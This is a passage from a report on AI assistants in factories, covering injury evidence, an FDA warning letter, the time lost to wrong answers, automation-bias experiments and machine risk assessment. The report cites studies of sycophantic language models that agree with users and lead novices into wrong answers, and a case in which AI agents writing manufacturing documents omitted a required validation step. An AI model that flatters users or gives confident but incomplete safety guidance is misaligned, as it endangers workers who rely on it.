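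This is only weak evidence that the assistants are safe. They are fairly new on the factory floor, and an incident database that draws on news stories won't include a crushed finger that no journalist covered. Official accident reports will also omit the connection if nobody asks about the assistant.

*Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a study by the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, covers 247 uses of AI reported by the regulator's own staff and by respondents to an anonymous online survey in late 2024. It found that language models were already giving live answers to health and safety questions. Respondents named over-reliance and mistaken safety assessments among the potential risks, but the study would not reveal injuries because none of the survey's seven questions asked whether anyone had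 been hurt.

About a quarter of the uses that Chambers and colleagues collected involved writing health and safety documents. The best-known figures on harm also concern such documents, not answers given to a worker at a machine. They come from a study by Tradesafe, an American company that sells lockout/tagout devices and other safety equipment. Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* (2026) dates the study to 6 October 2026.

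Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) gives the fullest account. In September 2026 Tradesafe surveyed 514 American workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. Thirty-six percent had seen an AI-written safety document with an error such as an outdated requirement, a vague instruction or a missing hazard step. Twenty percent had seen an adverse outcome linked to such an error. The most common were near misses (11 percent), followed by minor injuries (7 percent), failed inspections (6 percent), damage to equipment or property (5 percent) and serious injuries (3 percent). These total more than 20 percent, so some people must have reported more than one.

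There are good reasons to doubt the 3 percent figure, which would be alarming if it were reliable. Human Resources Director does not state how Tradesafe recruited its respondents or how many people the percentages refer to. If the 36 percent is a share of all 514 respondents, about 185 people had seen a faulty document. But only about 203 said that their organisation used generative AI to help write these documents, so nearly everyone who knew of such use would have seen a faulty one. If the percentages refer only to those 203, about six people reported serious injuries instead of 15.

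Respondents also had to judge whether AI had written the document and whether its error had led to the outcome. Many had little basis for this judgment, since only 31 percent of frontline workers said they could see how their employer produced its safety documents. And a company that sells lockout devices benefits when employers worry about faulty lockout procedures. The survey justifies further investigation, but it does not measure an injury rate.

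Its findings on review are more convincing, because respondents were describing their own workplaces rather than the cause of an accident. Among company leaders, 74 percent said someone independently reviewed AI-written documents before use, compared with 36 percent of frontline workers and 23 percent of safety professionals. In EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026), Tradesafe's vice president, Herbert Post, suggests that leaders may assume someone has checked a document when the people closest to the task know nobody has. This mistake would be especially dangerous with a lockout procedure, because an error in it affects everyone who services the machine.

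Firmer evidence of unreviewed AI documents comes from a small drug manufacturer, Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the company in October 2025 and sent its owner a warning letter in April 2026. Manufacturing Chemist, a trade magazine, reports that the letter is believed to be the first FDA enforcement action to name misuse of AI in drug manufacturing as a violation.

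According to the FDA's letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records, and had not properly reviewed these documents. It had also sold its products without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it is supposed to. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it had not known about the requirement because, in the letter's words, its AI agent "never told you it was required". The FDA called this overreliance.

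If the reply was true, this is a real case of a missing precaution, and the company missed the gap because, like the novice at the filling machine, it relied on the AI for the knowledge it needed to notice it. But blaming the software is also a convenient excuse. Relying on a chatbot does not explain why inspectors found insects and filth in the building, or why the company released products without testing them for microbes. The letter does not report that any worker or customer was harmed.

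Purolea has stopped making drugs, but if it starts again and uses AI for this work, the FDA requires an authorized person in its quality unit to review and clear the AI's output. A company has time to review a document, which may not be used for days. But the operator at the jammed filling machine reads the language model's answer within seconds, before anyone else sees it.

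## How poor answers waste time, and when lost time becomes a safety problem

A wrong answer can prolong downtime even when it injures nobody. Suppose a filling machine keeps stopping because of a worn valve, but the assistant identifies a dirty sensor as the cause. The technician cleans the sensor and restarts the line, and it stops again. Twenty minutes have been lost, the valve is still worn, and the shift lead wants to know when production will resume.

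### Where the time goes

Users lose some of the time before they get any answer. When a search finds nothing, they can't tell whether the fault was never recorded or the search missed it, so they naturally rephrase the question and try again. The Delft manager complained about this waste. An operator in the same study, *Knowledge sharing in manufacturing using LLM-powered tools*, said that a question had to be very specific to get a reliable answer, which can also lead to several attempts.

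Each attempt also includes a wait. Kernan Freire and colleagues report waits of 30 seconds. Three of these add up to a minute and a half, which is irritating but short compared with the other delays, though some requests got no response at all. Checking an answer against the manual probably takes longer. Trying a wrong remedy usually takes the longest, because the worker may have to isolate the machine, open it, change something, close it and run it before discovering that the answer was wrong.

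Kernan Freire and colleagues suggest that operators who cannot solve a problem themselves ask the assistant before calling a busy coworker. This spares the coworker some questions, but it delays the coworker's help with every problem the assistant fails to solve.

These losses have to be weighed against the time factories already lose. A Delft operator thought each team lost half an hour a day. That comes to two and a half hours over five shifts, which fits a manager's estimate of a few hours a week. Both figures are for problems that somebody had already solved, so they are close to the most an assistant could save by passing on old solutions. It would save that much only if someone had recorded every solution and the search found the right one at once.

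### A simple model

A short formula shows which of these losses matter most. Let *a* be the time it takes to consult the assistant, *h* the time it takes to get help from a colleague, and *t* the time a worker spends on a wrong remedy. Let *n* be the chance of no answer and *w* the chance of a wrong one. If the worker goes to a colleague whenever the assistant fails, the expected time to reach the right remedy is:

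a + n·h + w·(t + h)

The formula leaves out the correct repair itself, which takes equally long whoever suggests it. With invented but plausible values of 2 minutes for *a*, 15 for *h* and 20 for *t*, and with *n* at 0.2 and *w* at 0.1, the three possible outcomes look like this:

| Outcome | Chance | Time to the right remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 70% | 2 minutes |
| No answer | 20% | 17 minutes |
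| Wrong answer | 10% | 37 minutes |

Trying the assistant first takes 8.5 minutes on average, against 15 for asking a colleague at once. If the half hour a day consists of two such problems, the assistant would save the team 13 minutes of it. But if the chance of a wrong answer rises to 40 percent, the average becomes 19 minutes, and asking a colleague at once would be faster. The two routes take equally long when about 29 percent of answers are wrong.

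That is within the range Rossi and colleagues found with shipbuilding manuals, from 8 percent for precise questions to 56 percent for vague ones. If the assistant never refuses to answer, the formula with these shares gives 4.8 minutes for a worker who asks precisely and 21.6 minutes for one who asks vaguely, even if incomplete answers count as right. An assistant could therefore save time for experienced staff and waste it for newcomers in the same factory.

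The table also shows why the assistant should decline early rather than give a wrong answer. The worker ends up asking a colleague either way, but after a wrong answer they first lose 20 minutes on the wrong remedy. The bad assistant answers 40 percent of questions wrongly and declines 20 percent. If it also declined the questions it now gets wrong, it would answer only two in five, but the average would fall from 19 minutes to 11. The refusal has to come quickly, though, because a worker who rephrases the question for ten minutes before giving up loses half as much time as one who tries the wrong remedy.

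No real assistant can identify exactly which of its answers are wrong, so a designer has to choose how confident it must be before it answers. If only time mattered, the assistant should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded t/(t + h), which is 57 percent with these values. At night, when help may be an hour away, the threshold drops to 25 percent, which favours guessing when the operator is alone. A threshold based only on time is therefore unsuitable for any question where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

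The same arithmetic applies to checking. Suppose a check catches every wrong answer before the worker acts on it. If 10 percent of answers are wrong, checking saves time only if it takes less than two and a half minutes per answer. If 40 percent are wrong, the limit rises to ten minutes. So the better the assistant gets, the less time a worker saves by checking its answers, although an unchecked wrong answer can do just as much harm as before.

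The model understates the harm a wrong remedy can do, because it assumes that the remedy simply fails. In practice it may damage the machine or hide the original fault. The model also overstates how reliable the colleague is, by assuming that he or she always arrives after 15 minutes and is always right. It leaves out how operators react to bad answers. Managers at the Delft factories feared that two or three bad experiences might be enough to stop operators using the assistant, in which case it would save no time, however much it later improved.

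### A chat assistant against a dashboard

In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) timed 134 industrial decision-makers on three tasks, using either a chat assistant or a dashboard (a screen of charts and filters). The assistant used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model well behind the current ones, and could look up machine signals, alarms and maintenance records. The dashboard used the same data, a year of synthetic records modelled on those of real machines.

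The participants were junior, middle and upper managers recruited online, not line operators, and none of them had a stopped machine to repair. Their first task was to find the day in May when the factory used the most energy. The second was to choose the cutting machine that would benefit most from switching off automatically when idle, and a runner-up. The third was to weigh more than a dozen indicators and then assign maintenance, process and quality crews to three machines from different families.

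| Task | Time with chat | Time with dashboard | Accuracy with chat | Accuracy with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the day | 81 s | 118 s | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Choose two machines | 209 s | 181 s | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Assign three crews | 380 s | 339 s | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Only the first difference in time is statistically reliable. Chat was faster for looking up a single fact, but this advantage disappeared when people had to compare several facts. The accuracy scores run from 0 to 1 and measure agreement with solutions the researchers had fixed in advance. They acknowledge that the harder tasks may have had other reasonable solutions. Neither tool was clearly more accurate overall, though chat's lead in accuracy shrank between the first task and the third. The paper is inconsistent about whether that lead is statistically reliable in the first task, but its confidence interval suggests that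 it is.

Participants also rated how demanding each task felt, using a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. They found every task less demanding with chat, by about 20 points out of 100 in the first task and about 11 in the third. The smaller gap was still significant, although the paper's discussion section describes the advantage as having disappeared. So in the hardest task, people found chat less demanding but were no faster or more accurate with it. Someone who judges an assistant by how little effort it seems to take could easily overrate it.

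Figliè and colleagues then asked participants how likely they would be to act on the tool's output. The chat and dashboard groups were equally willing to act on it alone, and equally willing after a colleague's second opinion. The chat group was more willing only when they could first verify the result with another analytical tool. This is mildly reassuring, but it is based on what people said they would do. The researchers wrote the three questions for this study and treat the results as exploratory.

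There are several reasons to be careful about applying these times to a factory floor. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice and fatigue may account for part of the pattern. Of the 64 people in the chat group, 29 pasted some of the task text into the chat, and they finished about a minute faster on average. A technician in front of a faulty machine has no such text to paste and must describe the fault in their own words. One of the researchers also holds a senior position at Zerynth, which provided the access to GPT-4o and whose industrial analytics platform served as a model for the dashboard.

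Still, the times help in choosing a value for *a*. Two minutes is fair when the worker wants a single fact, but the third task took more than six. If consulting the assistant takes 6 minutes instead of 2, the break-even point falls from 29 percent wrong answers to 17 percent. The assistant probably also gets complicated faults wrong most often, which would shrink its advantage further.

The study has nothing to say about danger, because the third task told participants to assume that safety was under control.

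### Do delays lead people to skip precautions?

Lost time becomes a safety problem if it leads someone to skip a precaution. Lockout/tagout is an obvious candidate because it is slow. In comments collected by the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP, 2024), one practitioner wrote that operators cannot do many lockout tasks themselves and need an electrician to cut and restore the power. A technician whose first repair fails may have to call the electrician again.

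According to Safety+Health's *No excuses*, some workers instead leave the conveyor running, watch its rhythm and pull the stuck object out at the right moment. The magazine cites an OSHA estimate that compliance with the lockout rule prevents about 120 deaths and 50,000 injuries a year, so workers who take this shortcut give up a good deal of protection. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues had already noted in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006) that German accident investigations pointed to frequent deliberate bypassing of guards and interlocks. But these shortcuts do not establish that delays cause them. Kernan Freire and colleagues saw operators skip tasks that seemed non-essential to them, and managers at the same factories thought the operators were often idle.

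Better evidence comes from surveys that measure pressure and behaviour together. *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources* (Ghezzi, Probst and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,375 employees of 33 organisations. People with heavier workloads reported more risky behaviour, as did people in organisations with more production pressure. This pressure also strengthened the link between workload and risky behaviour. A good safety climate, meaning a shared belief that the organisation values safety, weakened both effects. The survey is large and its results are plausible, but it cannot rule out that bad management explains both the pressure and the risky behaviour.

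Hurrying may also lead to injuries even when workers don't choose to take a risk. In *Production Pressure, Cognitive Failures, and Injuries Under an Insecure Job Climate*, Lee, Tomas and colleagues (2023) surveyed 176 American workers twice, a month apart. Those under more production pressure reported more lapses of attention and memory, and people with more lapses reported more injuries. A worker under pressure might overlook a missing lockout step that they would have noticed on a calmer day. The sample was small and came from an online platform for paid tasks. The researchers measured both pressure and lapses in the first survey, and only injuries a month later.

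Experiments would better show the direction of cause. *Study on Factors That Influence Human Errors*, a paper about cabin crew, cites an experiment by Saptari and colleagues in which people doing assembly work made more mistakes as time pressure increased. That is close to factory work, though making a mistake in assembly is not the same as deciding not to lock out a machine.

Other findings suggest that more pressure does not always mean less safety. *Association of safety climate with safety performance in pre-hospital emergency health services* reports that ambulance staff sometimes cannot take precautions because a call is urgent, but it also cites studies in other occupations that found work pressure had no effect or a beneficial one. *When technology awakens willingness but stalls action* may explain part of the disagreement. In its sample of firms, moderate pressure was associated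 with better safety behaviour and high pressure with worse. The estimated turning points were 3.47 and 3.86 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average firm was below both. If this is right, an extra delay matters much more on a line that is already behind than on a relaxed one.

The evidence makes it likely that strong production pressure leads some people to skip precautions, but it is weaker support for the claim that a bad answer from an assistant does so. The surveys measure pressure as a lasting feature of a job or company, whereas a wrong remedy wastes perhaps 20 minutes on one night, and none of the studies involved an AI assistant. Repeated wrong answers could still contribute to lasting pressure. ISHN's *Deadlines can erode safety and promote risk taking* summarises a study in which rework caused delays, the delays caused production pressure, and the pressure led to errors and more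 rework. An assistant that is often wrong could add to this kind of cycle, and one that shortens stoppages could slow it down, provided management does not respond by raising the production target.

Ghezzi and colleagues' result on safety climate suggests that a factory has some control over this. For instance, the factory could make clear that nobody will face criticism for the time a second lockout takes after a failed repair.

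A wrong remedy adds danger even when nobody is in a hurry, because someone has to open the machine once for the wrong repair and again for the right one, and the lockout has to work both times. If every remedy requires reaching into the machine, 100 faults lead to 110 openings when 10 percent of answers are wrong and 140 when 40 percent are.

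## Why workers follow wrong answers

Workers can often discover that an answer is wrong by reading a gauge, opening the manual or asking a colleague. Psychologists have studied for about thirty years why people who receive automated advice neglect such checks, first in aviation and later in control rooms and hospitals. There appears to be no such experiment with a factory assistant, but some come fairly close.

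### Measuring reliance

The opposite of over-reliance is *under-reliance*, rejecting or ignoring a right answer. A common cause of over-reliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for and weighing other evidence.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that over-reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is a state of mind. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a survey of software engineers, most respondents reported some caution about using a language model's output without review, but many also said they routinely used these tools as their main source of information. Because trust and behavior can differ this much, a factory that only asks workers whether they trust the assistant will learn little about how they use it.

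A better method is to give people both right and wrong advice and count how often they accept each. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, did this at a Siemens electronics factory. Every available worker on one shift inspected 200 product images and decided which products were defective. An AI system gave each product a quality score from 0 to 100. Workers who saw only this score followed the AI in 93.5 percent of the cases where it was right and 13.6 percent of those where it was wrong.

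Suppose that such a worker inspects 1,000 products and the AI is wrong about 50 of them. At those rates, the decisions would be:

| | AI right (950 products) | AI wrong (50 products) |
|---|---|---|
| Worker follows the AI | 888, correct | 7, over-reliance |
| Worker overrules the AI | 62, under-reliance | 43, correct |

The worker makes 69 mistakes, whereas someone who followed every verdict would make only 50. The real workers in this group also did worse than the AI alone, averaging 88.6 percent accuracy against its 95.6 percent on a measure that gives defective and faultless products equal weight. Their main problem was therefore that they relied on the AI too little. A second group, who also saw which part of the image had lowered the score, did better on both counts.

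But these workers could check the AI unusually easily by comparing each product with a picture of a faultless one, and they typically took about five seconds to decide. People find it harder to judge the AI's answer when the image itself is hard to judge. In a second experiment, Senoner and colleagues gave 113 American radiologists the harder task of finding lung lesions on X-rays. Those who saw only the AI's score followed 72.4 percent of its correct verdicts and 42.3 percent of its wrong ones.

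A count of mistakes also treats them all as equally bad. Rejecting a good product costs a little money, and a worker who rejects a right answer from a factory assistant may ask a colleague. But a worker who follows a single answer that omits a lockout can lose a hand.

Workers who follow a wrong answer are not always over-relying on the assistant. A technician who checks the four-step pump procedure against its source, which is equally incomplete, has made a reasonable check, so the fault lies with the assistant and its documents.

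### Errors of commission and omission

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper about hiring, quotes a definition of automation bias by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. People make an *error of commission* when they follow wrong advice, and an *error of omission* when they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The operator at the jammed filling machine makes an error of commission by reaching in to pull out the canister as instructed, and an error of omission by leaving the compressed air on because the answer doesn't mention it.

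Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, measured both in one experiment. Twenty-three engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, a diagnostic aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps to take, which the student then carried out. The student could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs.

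The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, half of them also saw it fail to report two faults, while the others saw it work perfectly. In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 percent overlooked this fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen the aid fail in training.

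At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had experienced missed alarms had learned to watch for them but not to doubt a diagnosis. Similarly, a worker who knows that a factory assistant often finds nothing may still believe the answers it does give.

### Checking without noticing

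The same laboratory ran two larger experiments with this simulation, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). The 56 engineering students in the first experiment all learned to diagnose the faults by hand and passed a test before it began.

Fourteen students then worked without an aid, and the other 42 worked with one of three versions of it. The first version only named the fault, the second also listed the right actions, and the third carried out the actions once the student approved. The first two resemble a factory assistant because they leave the person to carry out the actions.

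Each aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Six of the 14 students whose aid only named the fault followed the wrong diagnosis, as did seven of 14 with the second version and five of 14 with the third. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly, so students who would almost certainly have solved it alone got it wrong because of the advice.

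Only seven of the 18 students who followed the wrong answer had failed to check it. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed. Students who caught the mistake spent more time on each reading than they had before, apparently because they noticed that something didn't fit. Those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace.

In the second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted it. Five of them had opened all the readings needed to check it, but four of the five could not recall them correctly, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, although the display had shown a much lower one.

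Safety rules that rely on workers to check the assistant's answers have a serious weakness, because workers can check an answer and still miss the error. Even if a log shows that a technician opened the manual page, the technician may not have noticed that the answer left out a step.

Students also checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. In the first experiment, they looked at 97.6 percent of the necessary information for the simplest faults and 91.1 percent for the most complex, which they could verify only by intervening in the system. The drop is small, but these checks took a few mouse clicks, whereas a technician may have to walk to a valve or isolate a machine and open it.

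Workers may also stop looking for problems too early. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) describes a simulation of quality control in a chocolate factory that tracked people's eye movements. When the AI correctly reported that a mould contained a faulty bar but highlighted the wrong place, people spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often, although individuals differed a great deal. Similarly, a worker who sees that an assistant has correctly diagnosed a dirty sensor might not notice that the fix it suggests is dangerous.

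### Experiments with language models

The evidence on language models is newer and less precise. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when they used an advanced language model for diagnosis. This suggests that automation bias is not limited to alarms and scores, and that professional training does not remove it.

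*Who's the Leader?* (2025) describes novices using ChatGPT to find errors in machine-learning code, a task that resembles troubleshooting. Novices who were wrong about the cause asked poorly phrased questions, received irrelevant advice and followed it into "rabbitholes". A technician who asks a leading question can likewise help to produce the bad advice they then follow.

Workers are more likely to follow wrong answers if the language model is *sycophantic*, meaning that it tends to agree with the user. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied sycophantic models with novices because novices often cannot ask good questions, pick out the relevant results or verify the answers. A worker may mistake the model's agreement for a second opinion when the model is only repeating the worker's own.

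Fluent writing may also lead workers to follow wrong answers. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models can state false things as confidently as true ones, and that citations and a tidy structure add to the appearance of expertise. Fluency probably does have this effect, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that had directly tested whether fluent wording increases automation bias. A study could easily test this by giving workers the same wrong instruction in polished and in clumsy sentences.

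### Conditions on the factory floor

Novices seem the most likely to follow wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
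|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With good advice, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. A factory that tested its assistant only on questions it answers correctly might therefore conclude that beginners can do an expert's work. The gap between the groups appeared when the advice was wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists were then right less than half the time. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures do not predict error rates in a hospital, let alone a factory.

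It is less clear whether working alone on a night shift makes workers more likely to follow wrong answers. *Check the box!* cites a flight-simulator study in which crews were just as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone. A second person who reads the same answer may therefore add little protection. A colleague who can see the machine is more useful, because they have evidence that did not come from the assistant. Tiredness may make a worker less attentive, but a worker who knows they are tired may take more care.

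Time pressure probably increases reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people have limited time and mental capacity, so they may accept an answer without verifying it when a task demands more than they can process. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) provide some support for this in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*. Some people operating a simulated chemical plant used the AI's recommendations only when they realised they had no time to work through the normal procedure. If factory workers do the same, they will turn to the assistant when they are least able to check its answers.

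A long run of correct answers is another likely cause. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, note that operators sometimes become complacent because a highly reliable system has worked properly for a long time. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concludes that making a system more accurate can leave people less able to notice when it fails. This is a concern as language models improve, although a better model also makes fewer mistakes for workers to notice.

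In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, six of 22 students followed an aid's wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20 correct ones. The difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't suggest that reliance builds up steadily over a few hours. Seeing the aid make a mistake beforehand mattered much more. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen one followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

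### How far students can stand in for operators

Most of the process-control evidence comes from students. Manzey and colleagues consider engineering students more or less similar to the people who operate such systems. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), which used the simulated chemical plant, had 92 participants, mainly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. They can reasonably stand in for a newly hired process engineer, but not for an operator who has run the same line for 15 years and can hear when something is wrong with a pump.

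Online participants, such as the managers in the study by Figliè and colleagues, are further removed from factory conditions, because they have no machine in front of them to check the on-screen answer against.

Nobody in these experiments could be seriously injured, which might also make them less careful than a real technician. But people who know that researchers are watching and have just warned them about errors may check more than they would during normal work.

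Studies have found automation bias in professionals as well as students. The share of people who followed wrong advice ranged from 4.5 percent among students who had already seen the aid fail to 74 percent in the study by Bahner and colleagues, which used nearly the same simulation. The experiments are good evidence that the problem exists and that some conditions make it worse, but the range is too wide to predict how often workers in a particular factory will follow a wrong answer.

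### Loss of skill

Workers who use an assistant for years may lose the ability to work without it and the knowledge they need to catch its mistakes. Manzey and colleagues tested for this over a much shorter period, taking students' aids away after two hours. The students still diagnosed faults as accurately as before, and did so faster, probably because of practice. Those whose aid had carried out the repairs became slightly worse at controlling the system by hand, while the other aided students improved.

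This is mildly reassuring for assistants that leave the action to the worker. But the researchers warn that effects that normally take months or years to develop may not appear within hours. The students had also learned to diagnose faults before they received any help. A new operator who has an assistant from the first day may never acquire the skill, and a test for skill *loss* would not detect that.

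Operators may also lose track of what the plant is doing. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) found that an AI system improved operators' performance and reduced their mental workload, but warned that they may become less aware of the situation if they rely too heavily on its guidance. An operator who has followed several steps without understanding them is poorly prepared to respond when the next one doesn't work.

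Ibrahim and colleagues sensibly distinguish between relying on a calculator and relying on a language model. Losing the ability to do sums quickly matters little, because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. Language models are not yet as reliable, and judgement is a much broader skill. In a factory, the equivalent of mental arithmetic might be remembering error codes. But workers need to be able to tell whether a pipe is still under pressure even when the assistant is unavailable.

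### Ignoring good advice

Workers can also rely too little on an assistant, as the Siemens workers did. In *Lessons Learnt*, Amazu and colleagues observed that many people with access to the AI preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought they conflicted and stopped using the AI. Some did not immediately notice its suggestions. The researchers did not count how often each happened, but the pattern is believable. A factory that gives workers both a written procedure and an assistant should expect many of them to choose the procedure.

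Trust is also slow to recover. When the aid in the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues began with a wrong diagnosis, students' trust fell sharply, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore it. A team that asks two questions a day would need two working weeks to get that many. Recovery could take much longer in a factory because workers, unlike the students, can stop asking. They would then never see the correct answers that might change their minds. The Delft managers' fear that two or three bad experiences would put operators off for good is therefore reasonable.

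In the experiment, the students who had seen an early failure trusted the system less but later checked more of the necessary readings, 97.4 percent against 92.0 percent for the others. They kept this up even as their trust returned. A bad experience seems to be useful if people continue to use the system afterwards.

Ignoring an assistant can also be the right decision. A newcomer whose vague questions get wrong answers more than half the time, as in the Fincantieri tests, has good reason to ask someone else. Under-reliance becomes dangerous when a worker dismisses a correct warning. For example, if earlier answers contained many unnecessary warnings, the worker may assume that the reminder to release the air is unnecessary too.

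### Can an imperfect adviser still make work safer?

Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that an assistant that is often wrong can still have a place near a dangerous machine. People miss hazards too, especially when they are tired or have grown used to them, and an AI does not get tired. The important measure is how often the person and the AI miss the same hazard.

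If a person misses 20 percent of hazards, an AI misses 30 percent, and their errors are independent, both miss a hazard 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent of the time. Adding the AI cuts missed hazards by more than two thirds, even though it performs worse than the person. The gain is larger for a night-shift worker who misses half of all hazards, because the share missed falls from 50 to 15 percent. Radpour also cites a medical study by Liu and colleagues in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent.

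This argument shows why an accuracy score alone is not enough to judge whether an assistant is safe to use. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* provides older evidence for the same point. It describes a 1991 experiment in Halden, Norway, in which a diagnostic program improved the diagnoses of nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator.

Even the experiments on automation bias support Radpour to some extent. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students without an aid diagnosed about 91 percent of faults correctly, so they would make about 1.7 mistakes each over 19 faults. Students with an aid made almost no mistakes on the 18 faults it diagnosed correctly and an average of 0.4 on the one it got wrong, so the aid prevented more mistakes than it caused. If students continued to follow 43 percent of wrong diagnoses, the aid would still reduce mistakes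 until about one in five of its diagnoses was wrong.

But the calculation depends on independence, and automation bias is a way of losing it. Suppose the AI still misses 30 percent of hazards, but the person now looks less carefully because the AI has raised no concern. The result depends on how many of those remaining hazards the person misses:

| Share of the AI's missed hazards that the person also misses | Hazards that both miss |
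|---|---|
| 20% (the person checks as carefully as before) | 6% |
| 67% | 20%, the same as without the AI |
| 80% | 24% |
| 100% (the person no longer checks) | 30% |

The AI does more harm than good if the person misses more than two thirds of the hazards that the AI misses. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, 80 percent of the students who had never experienced a missed fault overlooked the first one, compared with 18 percent of those who had. A rate of 80 percent would make this AI harmful, while 18 percent would preserve nearly all of its benefit. The AI would help a tired worker who misses half of all hazards when working alone, even in the bottom row, where the miss rate is 30 percent.

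Radpour acknowledges that uncritical deference is the most dangerous case, but expects the errors to remain largely independent as long as the AI advises or audits. These two roles carry different risks, because an auditor can only add a warning about what someone already intends to do, while a factory assistant usually supplies the plan and can send a worker towards a hazard they would otherwise have avoided. The multiplication leaves out these errors of commission, which can be severe. Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports an experiment on patient monitoring in which accurate predictions improved people's performance by 50 to 60 percent, while the most misleading ones worsened it by more than 100 percent.

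Even without over-reliance, the assistant's errors and workers' failure to notice them may not be independent, because the worker writes the question. In the Fincantieri tests, 8 percent of answers to precise questions were wrong, compared with 56 percent of answers to vague ones. Suppose half of the questions come from experts, who ask precisely and overlook 10 percent of wrong answers, and half from novices, who ask vaguely and overlook 80 percent (the 10 and 80 percent are invented). On average, 32 percent of answers are wrong and workers overlook 45 percent of wrong answers. Multiplying these averages predicts that 14 percent of questions lead to a wrong answer that the worker overlooks. In this example the actual figure is 23 percent, and nearly all of these cases involve novices. A factory that tests its assistant and its workers separately and then multiplies the averages will therefore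 underestimate the danger, especially for novices, who most need protection.

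## Assessing the risk before an assistant is introduced

Safety engineers have assessed machines, components and procedures for decades, and most of their methods also work for an assistant that only gives advice. The main adjustment is to consider what a worker would do in response to each answer and how that would affect the machine.

### Starting from the machine

Manufacturers usually assess a machine's risks during design by following ISO 12100, an international standard. *Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025) describes the procedure. The assessor defines the limits of the machine, such as the space it needs and its intended uses, and then lists its hazards. For each hazard, the assessor estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the designer adds protection and the assessor repeats the steps.

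One common way to estimate the risk relies on three judgements:

- *Severity*: would the injury be slight, or serious and irreversible, such as an amputation?
- *Frequency*: is someone in the danger zone only seldom or briefly, or more often than once every 15 minutes?
- *Avoidance*: could the person get out of the way, or is that almost impossible?

A chart turns the three judgements into a letter from a to e, which sets how reliable a protective function such as an interlock has to be. In one of Iyenghar's examples, a motorised gate could crush someone passing through, but people usually have time to step aside, so it needs level c. The other two judgements are the same for a weaving machine that restarts while an operator's fingers are inside, but it needs level d because it moves too fast to escape.

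An assistant can change how often operators are exposed to a danger and how easily they can avoid injury, though not how serious a crushed hand would be. Operators may start clearing jams that they used to leave to a technician, which puts their hands in the danger zone more often. Avoiding injury depends partly on being aware of the danger, and an operator who has just read that the machine is safe has no reason to be ready to pull back. If an avoidable injury becomes almost impossible to avoid, a machine that needed a level c interlock now needs a level d interlock.

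The manufacturer may have made its assumptions about operators years before the factory bought an assistant, so the factory should check which of them still hold.

ISO 12100 also ranks protective measures. Designers should first remove a hazard if they can, then add guards and interlocks, and rely on information such as warnings and manuals only for the risk that remains. An assistant's answer is information, so even a good assistant does not justify leaving out a guard.

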